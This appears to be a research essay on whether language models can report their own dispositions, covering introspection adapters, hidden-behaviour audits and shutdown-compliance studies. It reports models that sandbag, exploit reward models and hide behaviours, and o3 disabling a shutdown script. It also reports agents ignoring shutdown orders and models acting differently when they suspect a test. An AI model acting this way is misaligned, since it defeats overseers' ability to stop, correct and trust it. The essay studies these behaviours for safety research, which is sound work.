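A model that prompts a copy of itself learns about itself by observation. It receives the copy's answer as text, just as it would another person's, and a user who sent the same prompt would learn the same thing. Like a report based on transcripts, the model's report is then grounded but neither internal nor private. Ryle thought people learn their own dispositions in much the same way, although a person has to wait for a suitable occasion and cannot test an exact duplicate.

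Observation also requires the test situation to resemble the real one. Blandfort and Pawar ran models on invented scenarios instead of asking them questions. For blackmail and the other extreme behaviours, this predicted the measured rates much better (+0.56) than showing models the exact scenarios and asking what they would do (+0.18). Across all nine evaluations, however, this method scored only +0.14.

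### Short answers and long tasks

The best evidence for simulation comes from short answers. Binder and colleagues' models could predict their own behaviour when the answer was a word or a choice, but failed when it was a story. We would expect this if a model works out its response internally and then reads off a property of it. A model can do both before writing anything if the response is a single word, but a story depends on hundreds of tokens that it has not yet chosen, each of which affects the later ones.

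Blandfort and Pawar found another possible sign of simulation. When they showed models the exact exam questions and asked how a different, named model would do, the models' predictions fitted their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question may lead a model to start answering it, which could affect its predictions about any model. But the result comes from preliminary data, and a related self-advantage on the same evaluation nearly disappeared in the final test.

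For a long task, the propensity to behave in some way, b, is a sum over every course that the task could take:

p(b | c) = Σ p(τ | c), summed over the runs τ in which b occurs

Each run τ includes the model's own actions and whatever the user, the software or other people do in response. A model that answers immediately cannot work through every possible run. Even a single run is hard to predict. A model that predicted each of its actions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 steps of a task right only about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

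A model does not always need to predict every step. If an agent will refuse a request however the conversation goes, predicting its response to the opening message is enough. Prediction is harder when the behaviour depends on something that happens along the way, such as a customer who keeps insisting or an error that ruins an hour's work.

A model that reasons in writing can simulate more steps. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, reasoning improved item-informed self-prediction for two of the three large models, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general. An outsider can also read a written simulation, and the model still has to invent everyone else's replies. If it imagines a customer who gives up after one refusal, it may correctly predict how it would treat that customer and still be wrong about what it would do with a more persistent one.

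## Can training make self-reports track dispositions?

Language models mostly describe their own behaviour badly unless they are trained to do so, but this training may only teach a model to repeat a description that it would still give if its behaviour changed. Three recent methods aim to make reports track dispositions, and none of them trains a single model on a fixed description of itself.

### One adapter for many models

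The method in *Introspection Adapters* uses hundreds of models at once, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling. To make most of these models, the researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to show the behaviour, kept the replies that did, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. They planned 682 models in eight categories.

They then trained a single LoRA adapter on many of these models together. At each step, they attached the adapter to a few models and asked each a general question about its unusual habits. They then adjusted the adapter so that each model came closer to describing its own behaviour correctly. If M is the original model, Δᵢ is the fine-tuning that gave model i its behaviour, and A is the shared adapter, the model that answers is

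M + Δᵢ + A

Because M and A are the same in every case and only Δᵢ differs, each model can give a different correct answer to the same question only if its answer depends on Δᵢ. A final round of direct preference optimisation favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and were trained not to confess them. Another language model investigated each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator used the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter itself produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. Both measures are generous because a single correct answer counts as success, even if the others are wrong.

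A harder case was a model that had learned to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, a system that scores answers during training. It had 52 habits that served this goal. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without. One of the 16 was a habit that nobody had trained into it directly. But it never reported trying to get high scores from the reward model. The researchers had trained the adapter to report one behaviour per model, which may be why the model didn't report what its habits had in common. Knowing the goal would help predict what the model would do in situations that none of the habits covers.

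The adapter can also identify the kind of behaviour but get the details wrong. The researchers tried it on two models that *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform on tests. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers claimed some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for misaligned models that did not sandbag. Most of the answers named the wrong subject and invented a password, following the pattern of the adapter's training examples. Qwen similarly detected injected concepts but guessed "apple".

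### Dispositions or recent changes?

In these tests, the adapter's training started from a model, and fine-tuning had then added each behaviour to that model. Many dispositions that users care about would already be present in the starting model. The researchers ran one experiment on this difference, using two AuditBench behaviours: giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results.

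For the older behaviours, the researchers started with an AuditBench model. They fine-tuned copies of it to have various other behaviours, trained a new adapter to report only those behaviours, and attached the adapter to the original AuditBench model.

| When the model acquired the behaviour | Answers that reported it |
|---|---|
| After adapter training | 22% and 26% |
| Before adapter training | 8% and 10% |

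If an adapter responded only to differences from its starting model, it would have had nothing to respond to in the second case, where Δᵢ is zero. The 8% and 10% therefore suggest that it can detect some dispositions the starting model already had. The researchers compared these figures with the 0% that models reported without an adapter. But adapters also make models report behaviours they don't have, so a better comparison would be how often the same adapter makes a model report these behaviours when it lacks them. The researchers did choose behaviours unlike those in the adapter's training, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

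The lower rate for older behaviours has at least two possible explanations. The adapter may treat whatever the models it was trained on have in common as normal, which would make it less likely to detect a disposition they all share. Or it may have learned to leave the old behaviour out of its answers, because every model in its training had that behaviour and no correct answer mentioned it. In the second case, the adapter could detect the disposition better than its answers suggest.

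Even these older behaviours came from a separate round of fine-tuning rather than from the model's original training. When the researchers attached an adapter to the ordinary Llama model, many of the behaviours the model reported came from the adapter's training set and were not behaviours it actually had.

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models that others had published, often for purposes unrelated to safety. They scored each model's willingness to comply with harmful requests from 1 to 5 and subtracted the original model's score. They then trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer or riskier than the original in categories such as fraud or cyberattacks.

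A correct answer to this question can give little information about the disposition. A model whose score falls from 4.0 to 3.5 has become safer, but it still complies with many harmful requests. It remains riskier than a model that has become less safe by moving from 1.1 to 1.6, which still refuses most of them.

Yoshida and colleagues compared a standard adapter with one that receives the original layer's output and the fine-tuning's contribution as separate inputs. They also trained probes to read the answer directly from the model's activations. Each score below is the average of accuracy and a measure that penalises ignoring the rarer answers.

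| Test | Always the commonest answer | Probe | Standard adapter | Adapter with separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

Separate inputs helped most when both the model and the category were new. In one version of that test, summing the two inputs before the adapter received them cut the score from 32.5 to 17.5. An ordinary model does not receive these inputs separately.

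### Keeping a behaviour active during the answer

A model may also fail to report a behaviour because the question does not activate it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* presents Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), a method that tries to supply the missing activation. SAR requires a fine-tuned model and its fine-tuning data.

The researchers run the model on up to 500 prompts from that data and on the same number of ordinary prompts. They record its activations just before it replies and subtract one average from the other:

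v = average a(fine-tuning prompts) − average a(ordinary prompts)

They then train an adapter on 37 general questions about the model's habits, none of which mentions the behaviour. Training pushes the model's activations towards v while it answers. Too strong a push makes the model perform the behaviour, for instance by replying in French, so another part of the training keeps it describing things in English.

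SAR in effect turns a disposition into a present state. The question doesn't contain the trigger, but the adapter restores some of the activity that the triggering prompts produced.

The researchers compared SAR with a shared introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3 14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They scored both methods by the share of 100 questions that drew at least one correct description, the same measure they had used for models without an adapter. SAR averaged 66% and the shared adapter 39%. The shared adapter succeeded on every question about a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, but on none about a model that switched to French entirely, for which SAR scored 90%.

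Both methods produced many false reports. The shared adapter attributed an invented behaviour to the model in 59% of all its answers, and SAR did so in 29%. Independent raters found a smaller difference between the methods, with the shared adapter inventing behaviours 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as SAR. Where the shared adapter failed completely, nearly all its answers confidently described the wrong behaviour.

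The shared adapter's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. When they retrained the phrase-inserting model with a larger LoRA adapter and different settings, the shared adapter's success rate fell from 100% to 10%, while SAR's stayed between 61% and 81%. The shared adapter had apparently learned to detect traces specific to one kind of training. If a new model using it did not report a disposition, a user could not tell whether the model lacked that disposition or had acquired it through training that left different traces.

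SAR might just summarise the fine-tuning data, so the researchers tested it at five stages of the French-switching model's training. They measured how much more French the model produced with the trigger than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. While this difference was 0.26 or less, SAR succeeded on at most 8% of questions. Once the difference reached 0.70, SAR succeeded on more than half. The fine-tuning data were the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned. The researchers ran this test on only one behaviour.

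The direction v also matters. Rotating it to an unrelated direction, while keeping its length and the angles between layers, produced no correct reports in 500 answers. But adding v to the activations without training an adapter produced clear reports on at most 8% of questions, compared with 89% for SAR. Evidently the behaviour's direction has to be active, and the model also has to turn that activity into a description.

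SAR's hardest case was a model that named former German cities and had come to volunteer German nationalist history. There it succeeded on only 13% of questions, compared with 33% for the shared adapter. This behaviour affected the model's activations even on ordinary prompts. If the behaviour adds the same trace d to both sets of activations, subtraction removes it:

(p + d) − (n + d) = p − n

Here p and n are what the activations would be without the trace. The researchers therefore took the ordinary-prompt average from the model before fine-tuning, which has no trace. The 13% figure includes this correction. A tendency present since a model's original training would be harder to isolate this way, because any earlier version without it would probably differ in many other respects too.

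### Explanations that follow a changing model

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about hypothetical circumstances. They gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked how its answer would change without the hint. To find the correct explanation, they ran the original model with and without the hint.

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Guo and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers, a technique called *regularisation*. The model minimised

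explanation error + λ × difference from the original answers

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The answers still changed somewhat, which provided the test. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it. The training label would say that removing the hint changes the answer to B. If the trained model now answers B either way, the true explanation is that nothing would change. A model that had only learned the labels would give the outdated explanation.

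When the two explanations differed on new questions, the model's answer matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern on two other tasks. In one, the model judged whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong, and had to say how its verdict depended on the instructions it had received. Its answer matched its current behaviour in 82% of disagreements. In the other, which concerned how a user's stated role affected refusals, the figure was 63%.

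Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. It did not occur without regularisation, and the model then explained its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. Similarly, the fine-tuned Qwen model's predictions of its own yes-or-no tendencies fitted its earlier behaviour better than its current behaviour.

A possible explanation is that when most labels are still true of the model, it can easily get them right by reading off its own behaviour. To test this, Guo and colleagues rewrote the labels throughout training so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched. At 60% or less, the explanations became poor by either standard.

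Guo and colleagues regard their account of when coupling occurs as incomplete, and other results fit it less well. The model still explained itself best when all its labels came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Guo and colleagues found the 70% threshold at a higher learning rate, where wrong labels do more damage, so the two results are not directly comparable. Higher learning rates also changed the model's behaviour more. This should have weakened coupling, but the advantage for current behaviour grew.

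The model could also explain behaviour it learned during the same training but never practised explaining. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to invented questions about topics such as "pseudoalloy microphases". It correctly explained how a hint affected its answers to 90.5% of these questions, and to 79.8% of similar ones it had never seen. On the new questions, it had no real answer and usually followed the hint, but it still had to say what it would have chosen without one.

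These results help answer the objection that a model predicts itself well only because no other model resembles it closely enough. Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the first model's behaviour and its correct explanations. The copy explained the first model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the first model itself. The copy had the same starting weights as the first model and much better information about it than GPT-4o had about Llama in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

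This kind of training needs behaviour that varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's role, the correct explanation is nearly always that changing the role would not change the response, and the model can learn to give that answer without using any information about its own behaviour. Rare dispositions therefore provide little to learn from.

### Does the report share the behaviour's computation?

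Guo and colleagues looked for a common mechanism with *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took pairs of questions with the same hint but different answers and different correct explanations. They copied activations from one question to the other, at one layer and one token position at a time, and measured the effect on the answer:

effect = (patched − target) / (source − target)

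Each term is the model's score for an output. The effect is 0 if copying changes nothing and 1 if it fully reproduces the source question's result. They then made the same change while the model was explaining itself, and measured its effect on the explanation.

In the coupled model, layers and positions that strongly affected the answer also strongly affected the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two effects. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without regularisation and 0.20 in the original model. Some correlation might arise simply because the question about the hint contains the original question, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 0.89 alone. It suggests that regularised training led the model to use much of the same computation for answering and explaining.

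However, the 0.89 concerns the answer the model gives *with* the hint, which is the situation it is reading about. Guo and colleagues also measured effects on the answer it would give without the hint. Those effects were smaller, and they correlated with the effects on the explanation in only one of the two directions of copying. The researchers cannot explain the asymmetry, though this test was noisier because the copied positions did not contain matching text. The evidence for shared computation is therefore stronger for the model's present response than for the counterfactual response it was describing.

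Atkinson and colleagues found comparable overlap between choosing and reporting in Qwen3 32B, without training the model to report. Their measure does not require anyone to understand the report, so it could in principle apply to claims that nobody can check. They consider high overlap good evidence that a report is accurate, but low overlap only weak evidence that it is inaccurate.

Another approach is to train the model to base its self-reports on its internal signals. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* found that intervening during training could fix the causal bypassing that ordinary fine-tuning produced. If an experimenter changes the relevant internal signal and the correct answer changes with it, a model that doesn't use the signal gets the answer wrong.

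### Is the knowledge the model's or the instrument's?

When a probe detects a disposition in a model's activations, the probe's builder gains that knowledge, not the model. The same may be true of an introspection adapter, even though it produces sentences. Researchers add the adapter from outside, its reports reflect patterns learned from other models, and Yoshida and colleagues' probes did about as well as adapters on multiple-choice reports. Adding ordinary helpful behaviours to a shared adapter's training cut its correct reports on some AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, apparently because this biased it towards reporting harmless behaviour.

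*Introspection Adapters* argues instead that its adapters draw out an ability the models already have. Adding a single fixed vector at one layer of Qwen3 14B raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. The vector was the same for every model, so it could not contain the answer for any particular one. The models must have supplied the information about their behaviour and most of the ability to put it into words.

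In further support, Atkinson and colleagues found that when Qwen3 32B could reason before answering, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, even at the stage when the reports it gave without reasoning were poor. The model needed no reporting adapter for this. However, the study covered only one training run, and the model may have worked out its preferences by imagining choices.

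Whether elicited reports count as introspection depends on the definition. *Introspection Adapters* does not claim that they meet Binder and colleagues' standard, and SAR's reports might fail it because another model could perhaps draw the same conclusions from the fine-tuning data. In SAR's favour, a model trained only to answer trivia wrongly often reported a general tendency to say false things. But human raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that an automated judge classified as general in this way.

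Introspective coupling comes closer to meeting Binder and colleagues' standard, because a near-copy of the model with the relevant data did worse. It may still fail Singh and colleagues' second-order requirement, since a model can reuse the computation that produces an answer without monitoring it.

When a self-report is used as evidence, its error rates matter more than whether it is called introspection. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model sandbags, and an adapter then makes the model say that it does. Such claims appeared in 33.0% of answers from sandbagging models and 15.8% of answers from other models. One claim therefore roughly doubles the odds and raises the probability to about 19%. The calculation is the same whether the model introspected or the adapter acted as a probe.

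The distinction helps predict where a report is likely to go wrong. A report that depends on an adapter may fail when the model's training left traces unfamiliar to the adapter, as with the French-inserting model. A report based on simulation is more likely to fail when the question leaves out something that would affect the behaviour. Success with an adapter also gives no reason to trust what the same model says without it. The model that exploited reward-model biases reported only two of its 52 habits when the researchers questioned it directly.

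## What would a model need to know to say how it would respond to a real shutdown?

When Lindsey injected a vector representing shutdown into Claude Opus 4.1, the model detected it and described an emotional response. Lindsey chose the vector's strength and the prompts used to create it by hand, though similar examples were not hard to find. The experiment did not verify the emotion, and it could not show whether the model would tend to comply or resist, because nobody ordered it to shut down.

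A model needs some representation of shutdown to respond to a shutdown order, whether it would stop at once or sabotage the process, so either kind of model could report the injected idea. The emotion would not distinguish them even if it were real, since people often obey orders they dread.

### What the prediction requires

To predict its response to a real shutdown order, a model would need to represent the situation that the order would create, including details that a short question leaves out. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single instruction greatly changed how often a model interfered with its shutdown. Researchers had models solve a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the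 researchers explicitly told it to allow itself to be shut down.

If someone had asked o3 beforehand whether it would tamper with a shutdown script, the right answer would have depended on whether it would be told to allow the shutdown. The question might also have misled o3, because "Would you allow us to shut you down?" suggests much the same instruction. General knowledge about AI assistants would not have helped, since the Claude and Gemini models almost always followed the protocol under the same conditions.

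The model would also need to foresee how a long exchange would go. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a kind of shutdown avoidance in which a model argues against the decision by citing transition risks, sunk costs or users who depend on the system. A model that argues like this might still stop when the user insists, so "I would comply" would be true but leave out the arguing. In other conversations, the model might persuade the user never to give the order.

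A model's response to a shutdown order may also depend on how much the unfinished task matters, who sent the order and what harm would follow if the model carried on. Even if the model judges the harm correctly, it may not act on that judgement. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that a model often went ahead with an act even though, when asked directly, it said the act would harm real people. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this kind of discrepancy a knowing–doing gap.

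### Shutdown orders in the middle of a task

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such circumstances matter. They took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each recording off partway through, inserted a shutdown request and had a model respond as the agent. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix problems in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, where they carry out tasks by typing commands; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding assistants.

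Biyani and colleagues gave seven models six kinds of request at ten points in each of 50 tasks or sessions from each source, for a total of 63,000 tests. One request said "Stop now, please", while others cited a production emergency, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check the request's cryptographic signature, which would confirm that the trusted operator had sent the request. They counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or continued the task. They also ran a smaller version on the two benchmarks, with no signature and no trusted operator.

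The table gives the percentage of non-compliant responses.

| Model | SWE-bench, signed | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, unsigned | SWE-chat, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
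| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen failed to comply with 0.9% of signed requests on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. The benchmarks also had different interfaces and scoring rules, so the tasks may not explain all of this difference. On Terminal-Bench, even a command that only told the terminal to wait could count as non-compliance.

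SWE-chat allows a cleaner comparison because all six kinds of request interrupted the same sessions at the same points. Qwen's rate there was 18.2% for "Stop now, please" and averaged about 3.7% for the other five. Kimi's rate was highest for the production emergency, at 7.4%, compared with 1.8% overall.

Non-compliance also depended on when the request came during a task. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% near the start of a task to 2.9% near the end, largely because it stopped dismissing requests as suspicious. On SWE-bench, however, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

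Biyani and colleagues tested how models respond to shutdown requests from the wrong source by hiding fake requests in files and query results that the agent read. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Models that rarely ignored genuine requests were generally the easiest to stop with a fake one. A model that says it would comply with a shutdown request therefore also needs to say whose requests it means.

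### One answer, several dispositions

"I would comply if shut down" sounds like a claim about one disposition, but Qwen's response to a direct request differs from its response to the others. Its overall chance of complying is an average over kinds of shutdown s:

p(comply | shutdown) = Σ w(s) × p(comply | s)

The weight w(s) is the share of shutdowns that are of kind s. If all six kinds are equally common, Qwen complies with about 94% of signed requests in SWE-chat. If operators send "Stop now, please" 80% of the time, its non-compliance rate becomes

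0.8 × 18.2% + 0.2 × 3.7% ≈ 15.3%

and it complies with only about 85%. Nothing about Qwen has changed between the two cases. It could know exactly how it responds to each kind of request and still get the overall figure wrong, because that figure also depends on what its operators tend to send.

For some models, the simple answer "I would comply" would be accurate enough. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 complied with at least 99.7% of signed requests from each source. Fable 5's answer would still need an exception for unsigned requests, since it failed to comply with 23% of these on Terminal-Bench.

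A model may also fail to recognise a shutdown order. In one response to the budget warning, which instructed it to terminate immediately, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", mistaking the order to stop for a deadline. A model could correctly predict that it would obey any shutdown order it recognised, and still carry on in a case like this.

An automated judge found that the model gave no justification in 52.1% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and simply continued its work. A model that predicts its behaviour by imagining a choice between obeying and refusing may overlook the possibility that it would continue without stating any decision to resist. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the judge examined, the model accepted the shutdown order but chose the option to postpone it, so whether these responses were non-compliant is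 debatable.

Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures either. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was valid.

These tests still differ substantially from a real shutdown. The researchers blocked the models' commands and recorded only their immediate responses, so the results don't show what an agent would do over the next hour. They also don't show whether an agent would try to prevent someone from sending the order, or resist for the sake of a goal it had acquired in training.

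The study measured behaviour, not self-knowledge, but researchers could check models' self-predictions against its figures. They could ask each model how often it would stop for each kind of request, then ask other models to predict the same rates. If Qwen identified the direct request as its weak point and other models predicting Qwen's behaviour did not, that would be evidence that Qwen knew something about itself.

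### When the model suspects a test

A model that stops in tests might not stop if it believed the order was real. Its suspicion that it was in a test would then mask a tendency to resist, as packing keeps a fragile cup from breaking. *Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a system behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. A model can be very good at recognising tests and still behave the same in them as it does elsewhere.

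Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes its tests of unreleased models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

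A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to detect cases where the thought did affect behaviour by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during a behavioural audit. It found evidence in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

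Without that information, it is hard to tell why a model did well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they were aware of being evaluated.

An invented example shows how much this could matter for shutdown. Suppose a model resists 1% of orders when it suspects a test and 20% when it does not. If it is suspicious in 95% of tests, testers will see it resist

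0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 2%

of orders. If it is suspicious only 10% of the time in ordinary use, it will resist about 18% of orders there. Suspicion could also work the other way, since a model might ignore an order because it thinks that nothing real depends on it.

A tester might well ask about shutdown, so the model in this example might suspect a test while simulating its response. It might then sincerely report that it would almost certainly comply, which would be accurate for an order it took to be a test. To predict its response to a real order, it would need to know how it behaves both when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, and how likely it is to suspect that a real order is a test.

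That likelihood may be high. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. SWE-chat sessions averaged 0.43 before the shutdown exchange and 0.79 with it included. In a separate collection, transcripts of real use averaged 0.81. The tested models may have been more or less suspicious than the judges. But if agents react as the judges did, a real shutdown order could make an agent suspect a test, and the mask would sometimes operate in real use too.

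Researchers could look for the mask by comparing runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This is becoming harder, because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. Researchers could also weaken the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether the model still stops. A change in its behaviour would be evidence of a mask, provided the intervention had not disrupted anything else.

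### Could the answer be a promise?

When people say what they will do, they are often stating a decision rather than making a prediction. A model's sincere "I would comply" might likewise be a commitment that shapes its later behavior. If so, the answer could turn out correct even if the model had no settled disposition before someone asked.

Some results are compatible with this. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' answers about sycophancy matched their behaviour only when both were in the same conversation. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to describe their own record, the training also changed the behaviour the models were describing. But neither result shows that a model was keeping a commitment, because text in a conversation can influence a model no matter who wrote it, and further training can change a model's behaviour for many reasons.

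Researchers could run a direct test by starting many copies of an agent on the same task and asking a random half whether they would stop if ordered to. Later, all the copies would receive the order. Suppose 96% of the copies that said they would stop do so, compared with 90% of those that were not asked. The question might just have reminded the first group about shutdown. A third group should therefore read the same exchange, but with the promise attributed to a different agent. If 96% of this group also stop, the reminder is enough to explain the effect. If only 90% do, it matters that the model made the promise itself.

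The researchers could also write the promise into the model's own turn. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 often disowned a word inserted this way, so a model might treat an inserted promise as no more binding than someone else's. A real commitment should also still affect the model hundreds of steps later, when the task is nearly finished and breaking the promise would let the model complete it.

Such a promise would not carry over to other conversations, so developers can try to create a more general commitment through training. As cheema notes, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave encourages it to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model trained on this document may sincerely say it would treat a real order and a test alike. But training could have taught it to say so without making it true, so its behaviour would still need checking.

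### How much should the answer count?

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is compliant, meaning that it would stop for nearly every signed order during a coding task. The observer asks, and the model replies, "I would comply". In this invented example, compliant models give that answer 98% of the time. Let q be how often non-compliant models give it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is compliant is now

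0.90 × 0.98 / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × q)

If non-compliant models say "I would comply" 95% of the time, the answer raises the probability that a model is compliant from 90% to only 90.3%. If they say it 20% of the time, the probability rises to 97.8%. In the first case, about nine in ten of these answers are true, but only because about nine in ten models are compliant, so an observer learns almost nothing from the answer.

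If the model says that it would not comply, its answer is more informative, and the probability falls to about 78% in the first case and 18% in the second. That answer is worth investigating even when a statement that it would comply is very weak evidence.

Asking again may not help much. Suppose non-compliant models give the reassuring answer 95% of the time and compliant models give it 98% of the time. If models choose their answer afresh each time, ten reassuring answers in a row would raise the probability that the model would comply to about 92.5%. But if those percentages are instead the shares of models that always give the reassuring answer, the probability stays at 90.3% however often the observer asks.

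The evidence on q is mixed. The flattering self-descriptions that Blandfort and Pawar found suggest that q could be high. But Vaugrante and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the harmful intentions that 15 versions of GPT-4.1 reported and how harmful those versions actually were. The original models' ratings of their own misalignment averaged 0.04, while the largest model trained on wrong trivia answers gave itself an average of at least 0.56 on every dimension.

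So some badly behaved models do report their bad behavior. But fine-tuning had made those models harmful across many unrelated conversations, and a tendency that general may be active when someone asks about it. A model that resists only when it believes a shutdown is real may have no active tendency to report when asked, in which case its answer would be more like a compliant model's.

Researchers could estimate q by asking models known to resist whether they would comply. Seven models are too few, but researchers could fine-tune many copies of one model to ignore certain orders, without training them to describe this behavior, and count how many say they would comply. The estimate would apply most safely to models trained the same way and to the same kind of order. Kimi, for example, might answer accurately about "Stop now, please" and wrongly about a production emergency.
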